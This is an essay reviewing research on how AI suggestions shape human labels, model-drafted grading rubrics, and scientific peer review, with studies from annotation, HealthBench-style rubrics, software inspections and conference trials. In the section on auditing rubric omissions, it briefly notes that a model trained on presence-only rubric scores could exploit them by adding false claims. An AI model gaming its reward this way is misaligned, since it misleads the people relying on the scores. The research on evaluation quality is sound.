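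In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people judged whether cited documents supported the claims in AI-written answers. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they started from scratch and 72% of the time when they edited GPT-4o's verdicts. Some of that increase may reflect people correcting their own mistakes, because when another person independently examined disagreements, that person's verdicts were closer to GPT-4o's than to the first human judge's.

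*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), from the same series of search-engine evaluations, ranked competing search systems using judgements of which documents were relevant. Having people edit or filter a model's judgements did not bring the ranking closer to the one people produced on their own. This suggests that editing does not restore what people contribute when they work alone.

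### Time and agreement in translation

The studies of translation errors by Zouhar and colleagues and by Riley and colleagues at Google found very different effects on the number of errors marked, but similar effects on time. Zouhar and colleagues' translators took 52 seconds per segment with the GPT-4-based tool's marks and 58 seconds without them. Riley and colleagues report that starting from a machine's list of errors took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. The reductions are small because a translator still has to read both texts. Zouhar and colleagues report that the time per marked error fell by more than half, but this figure counts every error that the tool marked and the translator left in place.

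When two translators both saw the tool's marks, the correlation between their scores out of 100 rose from 0.38 to 0.53. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the marked errors instead, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which they attribute to the prefilled marks. The scores out of 100 are better evidence of agreement because the tool didn't suggest them, but both translators had just read the same list of errors before choosing a number.

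Some of the agreement seems to have been useful, since the assisted scores correlated better than the unassisted ones with separate expert annotations of the same translations. But there was also a sign of bias, as both the tool and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour systems built on the same model as the tool, and they advise against using such data to test automatic metrics. Doing so would repeat the parser problem.

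Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Zouhar and colleagues also measured how often a small sample of texts ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as the full data did. With ten texts, the rankings matched 82% of the time for unassisted translators, 84% for assisted translators and 86% for the tool alone. As the researchers point out, the tool does well because it is effectively a single annotator, so there is no disagreement between annotators.

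In Google's study, two translators working on the same text marked more of the same words even though they started from lists by different machines. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 to 0.38 for Chinese to English and from 0.35 to 0.42 for English to German, and a shared list can't explain the increase. The machines may have helped both translators find real errors, or the machines may have made some of the same mistakes, as the two parsers did. Looking at the text again may also have raised agreement, since every translator had already marked it once. Agreement rose by about as much when translators rechecked lists made only by people.

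*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people working without model suggestions agreed with each other about which words were wrong significantly more than models agreed with them. People apparently share some sense of what counts as an error that the models lack, and their labels could stop reflecting it if they drift towards a model's.

How many errors an AI tool adds to raters' counts depends on how thoroughly they search without it. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists mark errors in English-to-Russian translations from a major annual competition, without time pressure. The competition's own raters had spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. The linguists spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66. A third group, who used the same method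 as the competition's raters but took about two and a half minutes, marked 3.34, so most of the gain came from the people and the time they took, not the method. An AI tool could triple the competition raters' count to about 2 errors per segment, and they would still mark fewer than half as many as the linguists.

### Right answers and reasonable differences

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) divides labelling tasks into objective and subjective ones. Checking the repair bill in the swimming-pool summary is objective, because the article gives the figure. Judging whether the summary is "incomplete" without the engineer's warning is more subjective, because someone whose children swim there might miss the warning more than someone who wanted only the council's decision.

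When a question has a right answer, a model's suggestion can help raters correct an oversight. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who inferred facts about speakers from what they said, saw a model's labels only after giving their own. In several cases, the model's label was correct and the annotators had missed the clue. One such clue was the Italian comment "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

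But people can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) prepared greenhouse-gas figures, put errors in some of them, and asked 2,784 people to check them as if an AI had taken them from company reports. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. At that rate, at least two of three people would approve the wrong figure 77% of the time, and all three would approve it a third of the time. Anyone who used agreement to judge quality would count those unanimous approvals among the best labels.

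Each of these percentages is based on very few examples, because there were only ten tables of figures. Nobody worked without suggestions, so people might have misread the rules just as often on their own. The experiment is more informative about who accepts errors. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of them than sceptics did. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row made a difference. When people had to type in the right figure to reject one, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

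For subjective questions, researchers may want to measure the disagreement itself. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) studies ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and aims to estimate how labels vary between demographic groups instead of finding one correct label. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another, equally large, find a comment offensive. A model then suggests "not offensive", and half of each group accept this without further thought, while the rest answer as before. The figures fall to 35% and 15%, which halves the gap between the groups. But the chance that two people picked at random from the whole population agree rises from 50% to about 63%, so a project that tracked only agreement would record an improvement.

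Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, found a similar pattern in labels for online comments about the housing market. The same annotators labelled one set of comments alone and another by correcting a model's labels. They agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets, so differences between the comments probably don't explain the shift. But the annotators always worked alone first, so practice may have increased their agreement.

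Many labelling tasks include both minor details and questions of judgement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 people mark when events began and ended in surveillance videos and label each event normal or abnormal. With AI suggestions, they took 146 seconds per video instead of 190 and agreed with each other more. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly standardised the start and end times. That would be harmless, because it matters little whether a fight is marked as beginning at second 12 or second 13. Standardising the normal and abnormal labels would matter more, because those depend on a person's view of the behaviour.

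They report that assisted and unassisted labels were equally close to a consensus of six annotators, as evidence that the suggestions had not pulled people away from human opinion. But on average three of those six had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had shifted those three annotators' labels in one direction, the consensus would have shifted too. A consensus of only unassisted annotators would be a fairer test, both here and for GPT-4's score on the vaccine quotes.

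## What changes when the model writes the rubric?

When a model leaves a criterion out of a rubric it drafts, that criterion is missing for every output raters score with the rubric. In the most direct comparison so far, the models' drafts included between about a quarter and a half of the criteria people wrote for the same tasks. No known experiment tests whether human raters who follow a drafted rubric notice fewer of the flaws it doesn't cover. The closest evidence comes from software inspection, where checklists have had mixed results since the 1990s.

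A critic reads a finished output, so it may miss a flaw in one answer and catch the same flaw in the next. A rubric directs the rater's attention before she reads anything, stays the same for every answer to the prompt, and determines which flaws can lower the score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers leave out an urgent warning. A critic that catches this half the time leaves 150 omissions for raters to find by themselves, while a rubric with no criterion for the warning leaves all 300. A rater who notices the omission may also have nowhere to record it. Adding raters can produce a longer list of flaws, but it can't lower the score for flaws the rubric doesn't cover.

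### From a question to a reward

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot: "My father is 70 and takes warfarin. He hit his head this morning and now has a headache. What can he take for it?" Warfarin thins the blood. A developer who wants to train a model on such questions might proceed like this:

1. A model reads the question and drafts criteria for a good answer. *RubricHub* (2026) describes two other sources of criteria, which are documents written by people and records of which answers people preferred.
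2. A doctor edits the draft.
3. The doctor or the model gives each criterion a weight. In *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law used whole numbers from −10 to 10, leaving out zero.
4. A grader, usually another model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score.
5. The developer uses the score as the reward in training.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, is the best-known example of a rubric that people wrote. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its scoring formula:

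$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Here is a possible draft for the question about the father, with two answers scored by that formula.

| Drafted criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
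| Recommends aspirin or ibuprofen | −8 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **10/10** | **7/10** |

Answer B begins by telling the family to take him to hospital now, because a blow to the head can cause bleeding in the brain, which warfarin makes more dangerous. Answer A leaves out this advice. The draft rubric has no criterion for it, so Answer A gets full marks despite being dangerous, and training would favour it.

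A doctor who checks the draft line by line will find nothing to correct, because all four criteria are sensible. She has to think of the missing one herself. If she adds "says he needs urgent hospital assessment" for 10 points, A falls to 10 out of 20 and B rises to 17. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this defect "Missing Criteria" and applies the label when a rubric gives graders no way to evaluate a checkable requirement that the prompt implies.

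Penalties for dangerous content can miss dangerous omissions. The negative criteria in *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, describe things that should not appear in an answer, such as an overdose, so they can't catch missing advice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a broader criterion that scores harm avoidance from 1 to 5 and gives a 2 to an answer that omits a safety caveat essential for that patient. Answer A would get a 2 if the grader noticed what was missing. But the same rubric has a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which graders set by consulting a key that somebody wrote for the case before seeing any answers. If the key doesn't mention the hospital, the flag won't catch an answer that leaves it out.

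### How much do drafts leave out?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much better model judges do with rubrics written by people. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with already known human preferences. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final rubrics had four to six criteria. Models then chose the better answer in each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had drafted themselves, and with the human rubric.

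| Model judge | No rubric | Drafted rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Model-drafted rubrics usually helped a little, but far less than human ones. Across the seven models tested, switching from a drafted to a human rubric raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Today's models are stronger than these, but greater capability alone may not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge with a human rubric, gained 27 points from the switch, and much better judges gained about as much.

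The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. A drafted rubric would probably do less harm with ordinary answers.

Five drafting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and the best started from general criteria that people had selected. Writing more criteria didn't fix the problem. One method averaged 15.4 criteria per task, about 11 of which matched nothing in the human rubric, and still missed just over half of the human criteria.

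Some of those unmatched criteria may have been good. The senior reviewer kept only criteria that the annotators agreed on, so a draft would be marked down for including a sensible check that only one annotator had thought of. The human rubrics are a reasonable guide to what most people consider essential, but they leave out many things that could be wrong with an answer.

The gap was widest for safety. Judges agreed with people on 89% to 95% of the safety pairs when using human rubrics, but on 25% to 39% when using drafted ones, less often than a coin toss would. Only about 80 pairs were about safety, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek's drafts raised its overall accuracy by up to 19 points, but its safety accuracy was 31% to 39%, compared with 34% without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues explain that the human rubrics specified when a model should refuse, which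 the drafts tended not to do.

A model-drafted rubric can also have criteria that favor the worse answer. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-drafted rubric checked the arithmetic, so it failed an answer that asked for the rate and passed one that assumed 3%.

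Asking the same model for more drafts did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 58.0% with its own drafts and 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from each human rubric. One likely reason is that a model's drafts share the same gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study, GER-Eval, which found that rubrics from a single model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from other models' rubrics. If a company uses one model to draft all its rubrics, the same kinds of flaw could go unscored in thousands of tasks.

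Model-drafted medical rubrics have a similar weakness. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared them with HealthBench's physician-written criteria and concluded that they captured some of the general intent but not the clinically grounded detail. In the warfarin example, a draft would probably include "uses plain language" but might miss "needs urgent hospital assessment". Drafts came closer to the physicians' criteria when the model was shown rubrics for similar questions.

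Human-written rubrics don't always do better, though. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for questions about scientific literature. Rubrics that a model assembled by pooling material from several reports won 70% of their comparisons, ordinary model-drafted ones won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. These results suggest that a draft based on several reports can be better than one based on the question alone, and that a rubric isn't good merely because a person wrote it. They don't show that the winning rubrics catch more flaws.

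### What happens when people edit a draft?

The obvious remedy is to have experts correct the draft, as the doctor did. Researchers could test this by giving some experts a draft, having others start from nothing, and comparing the resulting criteria. I found no such experiment either. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested the reverse, having a model rewrite experts' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. Agreement between human and model graders fell by 15% to 20%, but short examples in the criteria improved it.

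*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building a chatbot, whose experts reviewed draft criteria and could suggest changes or additions. In the first round, the criteria mainly became more descriptive as the experts clarified the guiding questions. That fits the worry that editors spend more effort improving a draft than looking for what it lacks. But the study followed only one team, and the team's developers wrote the draft, not a model.

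In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at people working from a model's draft. Their tool, EvalGen, has GPT-4 suggest criteria for checking a model's outputs. The user can edit, delete or add criteria, and then grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen writes several automatic tests for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the user's grades.

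The researchers first compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on two tasks. For product descriptions, the automatic system produced nine tests that caught 49% of the bad outputs. With criteria the researchers had chosen, EvalGen caught 73% with only four tests. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. For summaries of medical calls, human involvement reduced the number of tests from five to three, but both sets caught only a third of the bad outputs. The product result may overstate the benefit of human editing, because members of the research team had also graded all the outputs, and EvalGen chooses its tests differently from the automatic system.

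Nine people who build products with language models then tried EvalGen. Most worked on a task in which a model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Six began by asking for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs first, but all nine eventually asked for suggestions. They typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

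Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. But as they graded more outputs, five of those eight wanted to add criteria because they had come across new kinds of bad output. A person's feeling that a draft covers everything is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any answer in which some entity was not a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge outputs.

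Human-written rubrics have this problem too. The annotators for RubricBench never saw the answers, so they couldn't tailor criteria to an answer they liked, but they also couldn't learn from unexpected mistakes. A rubric that stays fixed once grading begins keeps its original gaps. In the EvalGen study, participants who wanted to add a criterion had to wait for the tests to finish and start the process again. Two participants graded before choosing criteria, and one of them said this had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. Another participant, who had not graded first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

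The study can't show whether the draft narrowed anyone's thinking, because everyone worked with one. People who wrote all their own criteria might have foreseen more or fewer kinds of bad output.

### Checklists in software inspection

Software engineers have studied a similar question with people. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students looked for faults in documents that specify what a program must do. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and published it under the same title. The specification for a water-level monitor contained 42 natural faults, and the one for a car's cruise control contained 26.

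Reviewers worked in teams of three and had two hours to read each document alone before meeting to combine their lists of faults. Some teams had only a general classification of faults to guide them. In others, all three members used the same checklist, with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the rest, each member received a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

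| Share of known faults each team found, on average | Free reading | Same checklist | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

These are totals for whole teams, so they come close to measuring panel coverage. Teams with a shared checklist found fewer faults than teams of free readers in all four comparisons. The difference was significant only for the professionals, and each method's result for them comes from only four inspections.

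The scenarios gave reviewers much narrower instructions than the checklist did. Porter and Votta estimate that all the scenarios together covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Teams using the scenarios still found the most faults. Porter and colleagues also report that scenario readers in the student experiment found faults outside their scenario at least as well as the other reviewers did. This is evidence that telling people what to look for doesn't necessarily make them miss everything else.

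Porter and Votta attribute the gain from scenarios to division of labour. They argue that reviewers with the same general instructions tend to duplicate each other's work and leave the same gaps. A rubric for a language model's answers is specific, like a scenario, but every rater gets the same one, so it doesn't divide the work among them.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether checklists help. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), 20 students found 43% of defects by reading freely and 35% with a checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. Oladele and Adedayo gave 17 undergraduates a similar task on paper and found that the checklist was significantly better. Ciolkowski's meta-analysis covered perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document. For requirements documents,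 teams that read this way did better than free readers but worse than teams with checklists, which suggests that checklists can beat both. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias in this literature, so the scenario results also need some caution, because they come from the people who devised the scenarios.

How much guidance a checklist gives may matter more than whether reviewers have one. The Swiss research magazine Horizons describes an experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves in which 70 participants reviewed simple and complex code with no checklist, a simple checklist or a guided one that specified what to check, where and when. The guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code. It didn't help on the complex task because it constrained how people worked, and reviewers who could work through the code in their own way with a simple checklist did better.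 Many outputs that companies now want to evaluate, such as long research reports, are closer to the complex task.

All these reviewers could write down any fault they noticed. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether a list affects what people notice, which seems to depend on the list and the task. They can't show how much information is lost when a rubric gives raters no place to record what they notice.

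### The case for using rubrics anyway

Rubrics make judgements more consistent. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's essay scores agreed more closely with those of two writing tutors when it used a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it didn't (0.76). But raters who all apply the same incomplete list will also agree, just as annotators who start from the same suggested labels do. Experts can also agree that a rubric's criteria are valid even when others are missing. They agreed 93.9% of the time on whether the criteria in *PRBench* were valid, and the doctor in the warfarin example would have agreed that all four of hers were.

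Lists also remind people of checks they tend to forget, as one comment did in the code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues. A drafted rubric with the right criterion could do the same for every rater and every output. Without it, a tired rater might skip a dull item such as the maximum dose. One EvalGen participant also said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

The strongest argument is that other people can inspect a rubric's criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined three raters' scores for 24 Korean essays by language models and six by students, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more. Spelling conventions and suitable register accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7% of the gap, and the models' essays always received full marks for spelling. A single overall score would not have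 shown how much these criteria contributed. With the separate scores, someone who thinks spelling deserves less weight can reduce its weight and recalculate the totals.

A rubric's omissions are much harder to audit. One warning sign is having few criteria that require something to be absent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that 90.2% of the criteria in its own rubrics require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. When almost all the criteria require content to be present, an answer can include everything required, add a false claim, and lose no points. A model trained on the scores could learn to exploit this.

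Tkachenko and colleagues use a pipeline to look for criteria missing from a rubric. A model writes an answer that satisfies every existing criterion, an expert-style review identifies what the answer still lacks, and the valid gaps become new criteria. The pipeline ignores omissions that matter only to that answer's approach. With the warfarin rubric, the first step might produce something like Answer A, and a reviewer reading it as a doctor would immediately see that it doesn't say the father should go to hospital. If the reviewer is the same model that drafted the rubric, it could miss that omission again.

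## Does AI help narrow scientific peer review?

AI probably does narrow peer review, but the evidence comes from comparing submitted reviews, not from an experiment. At ICLR, the average overlap between the criticisms in two reviews of the same paper rose from 12% for the 2026 conference to 21% for 2027, and reviews that look AI-written overlap more than those that don't. Two large trials have tested AI help for reviewers, but neither gave reviewers an AI critique of the paper before they wrote their own.

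Journals and conferences send a paper to several researchers because each is likely to notice problems that the others miss. Much of the research on AI reviewing is about whether models notice different flaws from people, or whether authors and reviewers find AI reviews useful. A model can do well on both and still narrow the range of problems a panel finds, if everyone on the panel reads its criticisms and doesn't look for others.

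### What people and models notice

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read any code submitted with the paper.

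About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26%) matched nothing raised by the paper's human reviewers. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, close to the 84% for AI criticisms that people had also made, although slightly fewer were highly significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its code and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

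The models also missed many of the criticisms that human reviewers made. Together, the three AI reviews of a paper commented on the same parts of it as 83% of the human criticisms, but made only 46% of those criticisms. A single AI review made 27% of them, so three independent reviews would have made about 61%. The actual figure was lower partly because the models repeated each other, and partly because some flaws are easier than others for every reviewer to spot.

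Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that when they paired each criticism by one AI reviewer with each criticism by another, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. That sixfold difference exaggerates how repetitive the AI reviewers are, because longer lists lower the percentage even when reviewers share the same proportion of their criticisms. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5%). If they make eight each and share four, only 4 of 64 pairs match (6.25%). The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8. List length could therefore account for a factor of about two, which would leave the AI reviewers roughly three times as repetitive as the human reviewers.

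Criticisms by an AI reviewer and a human reviewer matched in only 5% of pairs. Replacing one person on a panel with a model would therefore hardly reduce the variety of the panel's criticisms, but replacing everyone with a model would reduce it.

The scientists also complained about how the models weighed problems. Their most common objection was that a model lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but the scientist explained that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Others objected that the models were too harsh on minor issues or demanded work outside a paper's scope. In 37 comments, scientists noted that a model had called something missing when the paper included it.

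Yet on average the scientists rated the models' correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewer. This is probably partly because the models were limited to five criticisms and had to choose their most important points, while human reviewers could also list minor ones such as typos. Models might do worse without the limit.

Models can remove some of their own weak criticisms. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each criticism in an AI review against the paper before looking for more. Across 271 AI papers, the share of reviews with a serious criticism that was unjustified or too broad fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. Coverage of known issues barely changed, at 95.1% compared with 95.4%. Other models decided which criticisms were justified, so the test could miss mistakes that all of them tend to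 make.

People and models also differ in the kinds of problem they raise. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI review systems with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. The papers were from 2021 and 2022, so the human reviewers did not have ChatGPT. In an average paper, both people and AI systems commented on about seven paragraphs, only people commented on another nine, and only AI systems commented on another 15.

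People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on whether its idea was new. They wrote 32% of the comments on experiments and 35% of those on formal mathematics.

Some of this difference may come from how the systems work. One of them, OpenAIReview, reads a paper passage by passage and checks each for problems such as wrong formulas, inconsistent notation and overstated claims. It also writes an overall assessment, where one would expect remarks about novelty, but Nguyen and colleagues analysed only the comments on particular passages.

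Instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe a system with a separate stage for judging a paper's significance, including a web search for earlier work. When they inserted errors into published papers, the system caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance.

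### A better review and a better panel

The strongest result in favour of AI reviews comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well for constructive reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did much better on every measure, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

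King and Worthington also mention two recent comparisons with conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from models rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

Human reviewers can miss serious problems. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. An editor who could have only one review might reasonably choose the AI review.

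But King and Worthington compared individual reviews, and say they did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewing. An editor who replaced three human reviewers with three runs of the best model might get excellent reviews that all identify much the same flaws.

### How authors and reviewers responded

Biswas and colleagues ran their system at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review included no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

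Authors and programme committee members, who review papers and help decide which to accept, then rated AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better on six, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse on overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

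Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions about what a hypothetical reviewer would notice, from people who chose to answer a survey, so they don't measure how many flaws AI or human reviewers missed.

Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. These figures could understate the AI reviews' influence, because people can report only the changes they are aware of. A reviewer who stopped checking the statistics because the AI review hadn't criticised them might not realise that anything had changed. Every paper had an AI review, so Biswas and colleagues had no comparison group to show what reviewers would otherwise have raised.

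Users of OpenAIReview's public website also liked more of its comments than they disliked (407 to 283), but they voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the disliked comments were false alarms, trivial points or requests for unreasonable detail.

### Do reviewers raise different flaws when they have AI help?

Neither of the two large conference trials directly tested whether AI help narrows peer review. In a direct test, some reviewers would see an AI critique before reading the paper, others would read the paper without one, and researchers would compare the flaws each group found.

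In the ICLR 2025 trial, Thakkar and colleagues offered reviewers a model's feedback on their reviews. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the feedback covered about 20,000 reviews, and 27% of reviewers updated theirs. The updated reviews became 80 words longer, and evaluators judged them more informative.

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), which studied the reviewers' experiences, describes this as "post-review" assistance. Each reviewer had already read the paper and decided what to criticise, so the feedback couldn't have narrowed that first search for flaws. Reviewers might have lengthened their reviews by adding new criticisms or by explaining the old ones more fully. The trial is therefore better evidence about improving a finished review than about starting from a model's list, and whether the person or the model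 judges first may matter a great deal.

The other trial took place at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to identify the paper's weaknesses.

Policies on whether reviewers could use models made almost no difference to scores, acceptance decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use models. In one of the two comparisons, area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, also rated these reviews slightly higher for quality, but their greater length may explain about half of that difference.

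A panel could stop raising a criticism without changing its average score, so similar scores don't show that the reviewers noticed the same flaws.

The trial also had limited power to detect an effect of AI-written text on scores, because the policy changed only some reviews. A detector classified 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy altered about one review in eight, the overall average would shift by only about an eighth of the effect on those reviews. The confidence interval for the difference in scores extends about 0.07 points in either direction, so an average shift of half a point in the altered reviews could have gone undetected. This estimate is rough, because the detector makes mistakes and reviewers can use a model without leaving traces in the text.

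Reviewers often ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% said they had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses, and 24.2% to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases. One respondent admitted that a model may sometimes have influenced their final judgement. Others avoided models because they wanted to reach their own conclusions first.

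In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran a very small study that came closer to the direct test. They gave four people a critique that ChatGPT-5.1 had written of one borderline submission. Under the procedure, people record where they agree, where they disagree and what important points the critique omits before forming their own judgement. All four said this was easier than normal reviewing, and two chose to consult the paper.

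Only two did so, which is worrying because someone who reads just the critique is unlikely to notice a flaw it doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues present the exercise as a feasibility test, and four people judging one paper can't show how often reviewers would skip the paper or what they would miss. The closest controlled parallel is still the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers who started from GPT-4's comments together covered fewer distinct lines.

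### Have reviews of the same paper become more alike?

Gusev compared the criticisms in almost 300,000 ICLR reviews. In 2026, a third review of a paper added an average of 6.1 criticisms that the first two hadn't made. In 2027 it added 5.5.

He also ran a detector of AI-generated text on the reviews, and it flagged 45% of them in 2026 and 63% in 2027. The detector also flagged about 40% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a model may not have written all of a flagged review. The table groups pairs of reviews of the same paper by whether the detector flagged neither, one or both.

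| Flagged reviews in the pair | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 12.0% | 21.3% |

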